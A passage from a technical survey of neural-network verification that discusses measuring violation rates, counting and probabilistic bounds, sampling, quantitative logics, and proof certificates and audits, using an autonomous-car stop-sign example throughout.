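
The second row might describe a car on a mostly empty road, and the third a car that follows another at a constant distance.

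The second row also shows why the overall violation rate can mislead. Every reading from the empty road counts as a success because g detects nothing there. Stop signs are also rare, so a network that ignored all of them would still satisfy the stop-sign claim on most pictures. The violation rate among g's detections avoids this problem. If g never detects anything, this rate is undefined, so the engineer can tell that the claim is vacuous, whereas the overall violation rate is 0 and could be mistaken for a good result.

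Both rates measure disagreement with g, so g's mistakes still matter, but we can account for them by addition. Suppose that g overlooks a stop sign in 0.1 per cent of pictures, and that in another 0.02 per cent g detects a sign but f fails to brake. Then f fails to brake for a real sign in at most 0.12 per cent of pictures. A proof of the stop-sign claim would reduce the 0.02 per cent to 0 but leave the 0.1 per cent unchanged.

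### Searching for a threshold

An engineer can measure the size of violations with an ordinary yes-or-no verifier by running it several times. For example, if the confidence property holds for one threshold δ, it also holds for every smaller one, so a binary search can find the δ at which it starts to fail. Xie and colleagues refuted this property for every δ they tried.

Suppose this point lies between 0 and 20. The engineer first checks δ = 10, then 5 or 15 depending on the result, and so on. Each query halves the remaining range, so eight queries are enough to find the threshold to within 0.1 (20/2⁸ ≈ 0.08). Counterexamples can shorten the search. If the query at δ = 10 returns an image with a confidence of 3, the claim also fails for every δ from 3 to 10, and the search can continue below 3. If some queries time out, the engineer still learns the largest δ with a proof and the smallest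 with a counterexample.

The result is the lowest confidence that f has on any image the claim covers. A single badly drawn digit may determine it, and f could be far more confident on all the others. The engineer therefore cannot infer from a threshold of 3 whether f's confidence is below 5 on half of the images or on one in a million.

### Counting violations exactly

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use a yes-or-no verifier to calculate the violation rate, which they define as the number of inputs that violate the claim divided by the number that satisfy the pre-condition. Their algorithm searches a region of inputs for one that violates the claim and for one that does not. If the first search finds nothing, the region's violation rate is 0. If the second finds nothing, the rate is 100 per cent. If both find an input, the algorithm halves the region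 and repeats the searches on each half.

In the obstacle example, the upper half of the range contains no violations (ignoring the single point 0.5). The lower half contains both violating and non-violating inputs, so the algorithm splits it at 0.25 and then splits the part between 0.25 and 0.5 at 0.375. Every reading between 0.375 and 0.5 violates the claim, and the other parts contain no violations, so the violation rate is 12.5 per cent.

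Three cuts are enough here because 0.375 is one of the cutting points. If g detected obstacles only above 0.4, repeated halving would never hit the boundary exactly and the algorithm would not stop. Marzari and colleagues therefore assume that inputs lie on a grid. In their two-input example, each input takes 101 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 combinations, 8,951 (87.7 per cent) violate the property.

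Counting violations is at least as hard as checking whether any exist, because anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the solutions of some kinds of logical formula is hard even when finding one is easy. Problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem form the class #P. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in this class. Their proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network so that each solution corresponds to exactly one violation.

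In the experiments, exact counting quickly became impractical. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, and did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs and the same number of ReLUs.

### Approximate counts

Three years before NeSAL, *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proposed counting the inputs that satisfy a property. As in NeSAL, the property can refer to the inputs and outputs of several networks. The paper's tool, NPAQ, handles binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose neurons have only two possible outputs. If the inputs are also binary, the network and the property become a formula with true-or-false variables and a finite number of solutions. An engineer with binarised versions of f and g could in principle use this method to count the violations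 of the stop-sign claim.

NPAQ estimates the number of solutions by randomly dividing them among many small groups. It uses a solver to count the solutions in one group, then multiplies that count by the number of groups. The user chooses the accuracy. By default, the estimate has at least an 80 per cent probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. NPAQ produced an answer for 1,025 of 1,056 formulas, with a limit of 24 hours per formula.

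In one experiment, Baluta and colleagues reduced handwritten digits to 10 by 10 black or white pixels and counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels change the network's answer. The table gives averages over 30 test images:

| Accuracy of the network | Up to two pixels flipped | Five pixels flipped | Time-outs with five pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% | 0 of 30 |
| 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 0 of 30 |
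| 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 4 of 30 |
| 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% | 17 of 30 |

Baluta and colleagues' conclusion that the most accurate network also has the most adversarial inputs holds only for five pixels, where NPAQ timed out on more than half of that network's images. With two, three or four pixels, the network with 79 per cent accuracy has more. The difference between 10.3 and 11.1 per cent is also much smaller than the error that NPAQ's guarantee allows. The estimates are probably more accurate than guaranteed, since stricter settings changed the counts on three other formulas by only about 10 per cent.

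The researchers also tested whether training on adversarial examples made the networks more robust. This training lowered the estimated number of adversarial inputs in only 5 of 16 cases. A yes-or-no verifier cannot make this comparison if every network has at least one adversarial input.

For ordinary networks, Marzari and colleagues propose CountingProVe, a randomised method. It samples violations and cuts the input region at their median, so that each side contains roughly half of them. It then keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count. It estimates the count for the whole region by doubling this exact count once for each cut.

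An unlucky choice of sides can make the estimate far too high. CountingProVe therefore lowers each estimate slightly and takes the smallest of 350 runs as a lower limit on the violation rate. The probability that a single run is still too high can be up to 98.6 per cent, but the probability that all 350 are too high is below 1 per cent. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper limit.

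Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on a requirement violated by 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. It took about four hours for each of the five networks they list, and gave intervals for the violation rate such as 0.74 to 3.43 per cent and 2.35 to 5.22 per cent. All five networks could have a violation rate of 3 per cent, so the intervals are too wide to identify the safest network, which is the first use they suggest for such figures.

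### Certain bounds on a probability

Exact counting gives no answer if it stops early, but the regions it has already settled can still be used to bound the probability of a violation. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute such bounds, which hold whenever the computation stops. The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the regions where every input violates the claim, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the regions where no input does. The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the undecided regions.

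Suppose again that g detects obstacles only above 0.4, so that the true rate is 10 per cent. Repeatedly halving the range narrows the rate to between 6.25 and 12.5 per cent, then between 9.4 and 12.5, then between 9.4 and 10.9. The bounds keep getting closer, although the algorithm never reaches exactly 10 per cent. An engineer who only needs to know whether the rate is below 11 per cent can stop here.

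Their algorithm, PV, uses fast linear bounds to settle each region and always continues with the most probable undecided regions. The input distribution can be non-uniform if there is a formula for the probability of a box of inputs. Correlated normal distributions lack such a formula, so Boetius and colleagues start with independent normal variables and add a linear layer in front of the network to create the correlations.

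PV can also combine several probabilities, as group fairness requires. A common rule requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80 per cent of the rate for an advantaged one. If PV bounds the first rate between 0.42 and 0.46 and the second between 0.50 and 0.52, their ratio is at least 0.42/0.52, or about 0.81, so the network satisfies the rule. Boetius and colleagues prefer such rules to individual fairness, which a bank can satisfy trivially by leaving the sensitive feature out of the network's inputs. The same method could bound the share of g's detections on which f fails to brake, which is also a ratio of two probabilities.

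Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, and that it eventually reaches a verdict unless the quantity lies exactly on the threshold or the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has positive probability. Their implementation does not account for rounding errors when calculating probabilities. An older fairness benchmark uses networks with two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons. On the cases that both PV and an earlier tool solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and the earlier tool 44 seconds. In a robustness study of ACAS Xu, PV took 21 seconds on average, while the earlier tool for that study had taken 33 minutes.

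These examples all have few inputs. Boetius and colleagues designed a harder benchmark with up to eight inputs, and PV solved seven of its eight instances within an hour. PV splits the input space into boxes, and the number of boxes explodes on images, as it does for other methods that split inputs.

### Describing where the property holds

Knowing that the violations lie between 0.375 and 0.5 is more useful for repairing f than knowing that the violation rate is 12.5 per cent. The set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is called its preimage. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks, which can have exponentially many linear pieces. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore approximates it with polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. An under-approximation contains only inputs from the preimage but may miss some, whereas an over-approximation contains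 the whole preimage and possibly other inputs.

In the obstacle example, the linear relaxation described earlier bounds the share of readings for which f scores braking above driving on. The score for braking is x and the score for driving on is at most 1.5 − 1.5x, so braking certainly scores higher when x > 0.6. This under-approximation covers 40 per cent of the range. The score for driving on is also at least 1.5 − 2x, so braking can score higher only when x > 0.5. The true share is therefore between 40 and 50 per cent. Obtaining these bounds requires no splitting of the range, whereas a method that only accepts or rejects whole boxes could not decide any part of the range in its first step. PREMAP then splits the region or individual neurons to improve the approximation.

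Zhang and colleagues use under-approximations to check quantitative properties. In their example, a network assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots, and the property requires it to assign at least 90 per cent of the first lot's area to that lot. An under-approximation that covers 90 per cent of the area proves the property. A similar calculation in *When to Trust AI* (2023) proves a property with an under-approximation that covers 94.3 per cent of the region.

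An over-approximation of the violations can prove that enough inputs are safe, because every input outside it is safe. An earlier version of the method, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), is therefore too strict in dismissing over-approximations as unusable for quantitative verification. The objection does hold for over-approximations of the safe inputs, which cannot prove that enough inputs are safe.

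The proportion of volume on which a property holds is also useful only if it matches the probability of interest. A property that holds over 90 per cent of a parking lot's area holds for 90 per cent of arrivals only if vehicles are equally likely to be anywhere in the lot. Most of the volume of an image input space consists of noise, so a property that holds for 99 per cent of that volume could still fail on every photograph.

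### Sampling

The simplest way to estimate a frequency is to run the networks on random inputs. Suppose 3,000 independent samples produce no violation. If the true violation rate were 0.1 per cent, the probability of this result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

We can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, n samples without a violation give an upper limit on the rate of about 3/n.

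This calculation does not depend on the number of neurons or inputs, so sampling works for networks far too large for any verifier. The samples must be independent and come from the distribution of interest. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The final check also needs new samples, because a network chosen for its good results on the old ones will look better on them than it is.

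When violations are fairly common, sampling is hard to improve on. If 300 out of 10,000 random inputs violate a property, the 99 per cent confidence interval for the violation rate is about 2.6 to 3.4 per cent. This is narrower than the intervals that CountingProVe produced for ACAS Xu, and running such a small network 10,000 times takes far less than four hours. CountingProVe's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so it offers no more certainty than sampling.

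Sampling is much weaker when violations are rare. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, an engineer needs about three billion samples without a violation. Sampling also cannot reliably distinguish a single violation among 2¹⁰⁰ possible images from none. Baluta and colleagues note that no fast randomised method can estimate every such count to within a fixed factor, unless NP problems are much easier than most computer scientists believe. Such a method could decide whether a violation exists by checking whether its estimate is zero. For high-risk uses, Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty, and rare violations are the strongest reason to compute them.

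Sampling also works well with local proofs. An engineer can pick random test images, try to prove robustness around each, and report the share of proofs that succeed, which estimates how often such a proof would succeed for new images.

### Degrees of truth

Some logics measure the size of a violation directly by assigning each formula a number instead of "true" or "false". Engineers mainly use this number as a loss to minimize during training, as in Vehicle.

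One simple method scores each comparison by how far the network falls short of it, with a negative score if the network meets the requirement with room to spare. The score for "A and B" is the larger of the two scores. If A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.2, the result is 0.3. Reducing B's score to 0.1 does not change the result, so the score used in training does not reflect the improvement.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, replace the maximum with a smooth version. If a and b are the values of A and B, then "A and B" has the value

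(1/p) · ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ).

The number p determines how closely the formula follows the maximum. With p = 10, shortfalls of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B give 0.331, and reducing B's shortfall to 0.1 lowers the result to 0.313. During training, reducing either shortfall now lowers the result. For "A or B", the logic uses a smooth version of the minimum.

However, "A and A" no longer has the same value as A. With p = 10, a shortfall of 0.3 becomes 0.369 if the engineer writes the same requirement twice. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation can always respond to both requirements, give "A and A" the same value as A, and give a longer formula the same value however it is bracketed.

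The numbers are also an unreliable test of whether a property holds. If A and B both fail by 0.05, "A or B" is false, but with p = 10 its value is −0.019, which wrongly indicates that it holds. Increasing p makes this error disappear, but it also removes the smoothness that training needs.

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should give up the yes-or-no standard for satisfying a specification. They compare two almost identical functions, one just inside a robustness limit and one just outside, and consider it unreasonable to give them opposite verdicts. They also criticise an earlier logic, DL2, whose loss is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the specification, because in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0. For specifications without quantifiers, they prove that the loss in their own logic corresponds exactly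 to the degree to which a network satisfies the specification. The theorem uses their logic's definition of satisfaction, so a low loss does not prove that a network satisfies the specification in the ordinary yes-or-no sense.

A degree of truth also differs from a probability. In the obstacle example, multiplying both outputs of f by 10 increases the shortfall at x = 0.4 from 0.3 to 3, but f makes the same decisions and violates the claim equally often. The logic also calculates the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B alone, which is not possible with probabilities. If A and B each hold for half of all inputs, they may hold together for half of them or for none.

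Quantitative logic can still help engineers produce networks that pass an ordinary verifier. Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers with several logics, including a new one and DL2, and checked them with Marabou, which gives yes-or-no answers. One requirement on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes, was that the network should not confuse clothing with footwear. Marabou proved this for 97 per cent of the test cases after training with the new logic, and for 31 per cent after training with DL2. For a robustness requirement on handwritten digits, it did so for 46 per cent with the new logic and at most 10 per cent with DL2, but the results for the new logic varied by 23 percentage points in either direction.

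### When one violation is too many

*Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) suggests that for neural networks "the existence of a few counterexamples seems acceptable". This is reasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but not when an attacker can search for a rare violation and use it repeatedly. In that case, the violation rate under ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger.

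Even a low violation rate can mean frequent violations. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a network that processes 30 camera pictures per second would violate the property about once every 33 seconds on average. The violations would probably come in clusters, because consecutive pictures are so similar. Clusters may be worse than isolated errors, since a car can recover more easily from one wrong decision than from a full second of wrong decisions.

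Only a proof that no violation exists guarantees a violation rate of 0 under every distribution over the inputs it covers. A rate of 0.14 per cent on an empty road does not limit the rate in other conditions. In the obstacle example, the same network fails whenever another car stays at the wrong distance.

Some arguments about whole systems depend on this guarantee. Daggitt and colleagues' proof that a car stays on the road despite a crosswind assumes that the network meets its condition at every step. If the network met it only 99.9 per cent of the time and failures were independent, the probability of 1,000 steps without a failure would be 37 per cent. The car might still stay on the road after a failure, but the proof would no longer guarantee that it does.

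## Proof checking and audits: what a certificate covers

Daggitt and colleagues' proof that a car stays on the road requires that a network never violate its condition. The evidence for this is a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no violating input exists. A safety assessor who did not run the solver has to decide whether to believe that answer, and solvers have given wrong answers in the annual competition. The assessor could check a counterexample by running the networks on it, but an "unsatisfiable" answer provides no input to test.

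Proving the solver correct is hardly practical. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) consider it close to infeasible for a program as large as Marabou. Instead, the solver can record the steps of its proof in a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The assessor then has to trust the checker but not the solver.

### A certificate for the obstacle claim

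In the obstacle example with g = ReLU(2x − 1), the solver looked for a reading x with v ≥ 0.5 and y₁ ≤ y₂, and found a contradiction in each of three cases. A certificate lists the cases and, for each one, the numbers by which to multiply the inequalities so that their sum is plainly false:

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU in g off | v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0 |
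| ReLU in g on, ReLU in f off | x ≤ 0 and 2x ≥ 1.5 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 ≤ 0 |
| both ReLUs on | 3x ≤ 1.5 and 2x ≥ 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 4.5 ≤ 3 |

In the last case, substituting y₂ = 1.5 − 2x turns y₁ ≤ y₂ into 3x ≤ 1.5, and substituting v = 2x − 1 turns v ≥ 0.5 into 2x ≥ 1.5. Doubling the first inequality gives 6x ≤ 3, and tripling the second gives 6x ≥ 4.5. Together they imply 4.5 ≤ 3, which is false. Once the solver has found the multipliers 2 and 3, the checker only has to multiply and add.

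The checker also confirms that the cases form a complete tree. Each branching must split one of the query's ReLUs into "on" and "off". If the certificate left out the last case, the contradictions in the other two would not prove the claim.

By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution. A contradiction in d unknowns needs at most d + 1 of the inequalities, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves for certificates made of exact fractions. Two are therefore enough here, because x is the only unknown left. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one such contradiction grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

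The main difficulty is the number of cases, which can double with every ReLU. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the proof for even a small network may therefore need a lot of memory.

### Proof production in Marabou

The first certificates for this kind of solver came from Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, who added them to Marabou. Marabou represents a query as equations together with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The multipliers combine the equations into a single one, and the checker tests whether the bounds allow it to hold. One case in the paper's example leads to

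−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0, with x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0.

The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never be 0.

Some of the solver's steps rely on how a ReLU behaves. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. No combination of equations justifies this step, so the certificate stores it as a lemma, with a proof of the output bound and the name of the rule that gives the input bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

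Isac and colleagues tested their method on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" for 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates contained more than 1.46 million closed cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, from 16 queries. The researchers ran each of the 77 through cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which found within 20 seconds that the case had no solution. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, although some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding.

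Producing the proofs slowed Marabou down by 5.7 per cent on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries. The 5.7 per cent excludes any slowdown from switching off the bound-tightening techniques that the researchers had not yet adapted to proof production. An engineer who wants a certificate also gives up whatever speed those techniques provide. In 2024, Wu and colleagues still described proof production as compatible with only some of Marabou 2.0's features.

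*PICID* (2025) describes a newer version that tests each set of multipliers before recording it. If the test fails, Marabou marks the case for an external solver, which can repair the proof or expose an error in the verdict. The new version writes its certificates in Alethe, an existing format for solver proofs, so assessors should be able to use a checker from outside the Marabou project.

The 2022 certificates do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies each query before proof recording starts. Before that, a program has to translate the network files and the claim into constraints. If it misreads a weight in g, the certificate can be valid but apply to the wrong network. The mistyped VNN-LIB assertion that requires a number to be larger than itself would also receive a valid certificate.

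### Smaller proofs

Marabou derives many lemmas that are never used in the final contradictions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for removing them. For each closed case, the algorithm finds the bounds used in the contradiction and traces them back to the lemmas that produced them. It can delete lemmas that it never reaches, often while the solver is still running.

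A second step removes lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. Suppose the bounds imply that a sum is at most −2, and any upper bound below 0 gives a contradiction. A lemma lowered one of these bounds from 1 to 0. With the original bound, the sum is at most −1, which is still below 0, so the proof works without the lemma.

The table gives averages for the variant that first tries to drop lemmas that depend on many others. Proof size is the number of sets of multipliers.

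| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,000 | 53,100 | 66 s | 8 s | +8% |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,600 | 51,500 | 14 s | 3 s | +20% |
| CORA (digit robustness) | 49,200 | 11,500 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,300 | 34,800 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1% |
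| Robot navigation | 25,500 | 8,000 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | +7% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 55,100 | 10,100 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8% |

For the digit classifier, which has 1,750 ReLUs, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them.

Memory matters as much as time. On ACAS Xu, 57 of 180 queries originally exceeded the 16 GB memory limit. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of solved queries from 123 to 151. The two variants that also remove dispensable lemmas to make proofs smaller solved fewer queries, 148 and 140.

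Requiring a certificate still limits the choice of solver. On safeNLP, the best variant solved 818 of the 1,080 queries with 2 GB of memory, while α,β-CROWN solved all of them in the 2026 competition. This comparison is rough because the hardware and limits differed. But the fastest tools depend on linear relaxations, and Isac and colleagues have not yet extended their certificates to these. Their six benchmarks also include no global claims about two image networks, such as the stop-sign claim.

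### A checker with a verified core

Marabou's own proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it too can contain bugs and make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement, Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, a system in which users can run a program and prove theorems about the same code.

Proofs in Imandra show that if a case passes Imarabou's test, its linear constraints have no solution. They also show that splitting a ReLU into "on" and "off" loses no solutions, and that each of Marabou's eight rules for ReLU lemmas is valid. These results have not yet been combined into a theorem that a query is unsatisfiable whenever Imarabou accepts its certificate. The word "certified" in the title of the Imarabou paper therefore applies to the core of the checker, not to the whole program.

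The exact checker took about 106 seconds per proof on 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, and they expect to improve the speed. An assessor might accept a 2,000-fold slowdown for a small network that needs checking once per release. For the digit classifier above, whose proofs take the C++ checker minutes, the same slowdown would make checking take more than a week.

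### Exact proofs about networks that round

Exact checking removes the effect of the solver's rounding errors, but not the effect of rounding errors in the deployed network. Isac and colleagues (2025) note that modelling a specific implementation remains an open challenge.

Bollig's small network for the maximum of two numbers shows how large the difference can be. It computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

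With exact numbers, y is always the maximum of x₁ and x₂, and a solver could prove this for all inputs. Now let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −100,000,000. The first term should be 100,000,001. Near this value, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer stores 100,000,000. It then subtracts 100,000,000 and returns 0, although the maximum is 1. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, it returns 1.

Such extreme inputs are rare in practice, and an engineer can exclude them in the pre-condition. A safety margin takes care of smaller errors. Suppose a separate analysis shows that rounding changes each output of f and g by less than 0.001. The engineer can then ask the solver to prove a slightly stronger claim:

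v > 0.499 → y₁ > y₂ + 0.002.

The lower threshold covers readings that g accepts only because of rounding, and the margin of 0.002 ensures that f still scores braking above driving on after rounding shifts both scores. For the obstacle network with g = ReLU(2x − 1), this stronger claim holds easily, because f scores braking at more than 0.74 and driving on at less than 0.01 wherever the claim applies. For a large network, bounding the rounding error is harder, and the result may depend on the hardware, since different chips can add the same numbers in a different order.

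Without a certificate, researchers can look for unsound verdicts in two ways. In an audit, they search for an input on which the running network violates a claim that a verifier has proved. Desmartin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found that floating-point errors make such failures possible in verified networks. Researchers can also use a soundness benchmark, a set of false claims whose counterexamples the designers already know. Any tool that "proves" one of these claims is unsound. The benchmark catches errors that an ordinary competition would miss because no entrant finds a counterexample, but a perfect score rules out mistakes only on the claims in the set.

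The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 at least make this gap visible. The stop-sign query uses float32, so a solver that uses exact real arithmetic solves a slightly different problem, and its "unsatisfiable" could be wrong for the query as written. With the type "real", the query matches what the solver does. Roy and colleagues obtain this version by changing only the standard's description of the model format. The networks in the car still round their results, but the declaration records that the engineer accepted the gap, and an assessor can ask for a separate argument about rounding.

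### Specification networks from a regulator

A certificate for the stop-sign claim covers a formula that contains g, but not whether g recognises stop signs. An assessor will want someone other than the manufacturer to answer that question. Xie and colleagues suggested in 2022 that regulators could issue specification networks as references, to guarantee minimum standards in safety-critical applications. They also suggested that notified bodies, which test and certify products in the EU, could offer such networks as part of their services, and gave Germany's TÜV as an example. To start a public collection, they published the specification networks from their own experiments.

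The proposal's advantages are that an authority could test g far more thoroughly than a single manufacturer would, and that all manufacturers would have to prove the same claim. The authority would need to publish g's error rates along with its weights, since a proof can only carry over the detection rate that g actually has. It would also need to state which cameras, countries and weather conditions those error rates cover.

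A disadvantage of publishing g is that a manufacturer could train f to imitate it. This would make a proof easier to obtain, because f has to repeat g's false alarms, but f would probably also learn to miss the signs that g misses. Keeping g secret would prevent this, but then only the authority could run the solver, and outsiders could not check the certificate because its inequalities contain g's weights.

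If the authority discovered that g misses snow-covered signs and issued a better version, none of the existing certificates would apply to it. Every manufacturer would need a new proof, and some would also need a new f.

Standards already cover formal methods, but for properties that need no learned reference g. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Robustness compares a network's outputs with each other, so assessing it requires no g. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but does not prescribe formal proofs.

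### What a certificate has to name

A VNN-LIB query does not identify the networks it is about. Roy and colleagues designed its declarations as interfaces, and the user matches each one with a model file when starting the solver. The query can still be used if the file's internal structure changes, but an assessor who receives only the query and the answer "unsatisfiable" cannot tell which version of f the solver examined. Roy and colleagues add that people sometimes fail to record the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB, although the meaning of a query depends on both.

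An assessor should therefore expect the following details with any proof:

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| files of f and g, each with a hash | the manufacturer retrains f after the proof, or uses an outdated g |
| versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB | another version gives the same files a different meaning |
| the formula sent to the solver | a typing error makes the query unsatisfiable |
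| the input range | the proof covers readings from 0 to 1, but the sensor can return 1.2 |
| the number format | the claim holds for exact numbers but fails in 32-bit arithmetic |
| solver and checker, with versions and settings | somebody later finds a bug, and nobody knows which proofs it affects |
| steps that the certificate does not cover | an error in preprocessing goes unnoticed |
| a check against vacuity | g never detects anything, so the claim holds for every f |

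Vehicle already automates part of the first item, since it compares a stored hash with the current network file.

A certificate can sometimes settle the last item by itself. The certificate for the vacuous obstacle claim, with g = ReLU(x − 0.8), needs only two cases, one for each state of g's ReLU. Neither case uses an inequality from f, so a reader can see that f is irrelevant. Certificates for the 50 traffic-sign proofs might have shown in the same way whether those proofs were vacuous.

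If a certificate uses no constraints from f, the claim is vacuous. The claim may still be vacuous if the certificate does use them, because a solver may use constraints it did not need. The assessor should therefore also ask for an input that g accepts, preferably a labelled photograph of a real stop sign. Checking that g accepts it takes a single run of g.
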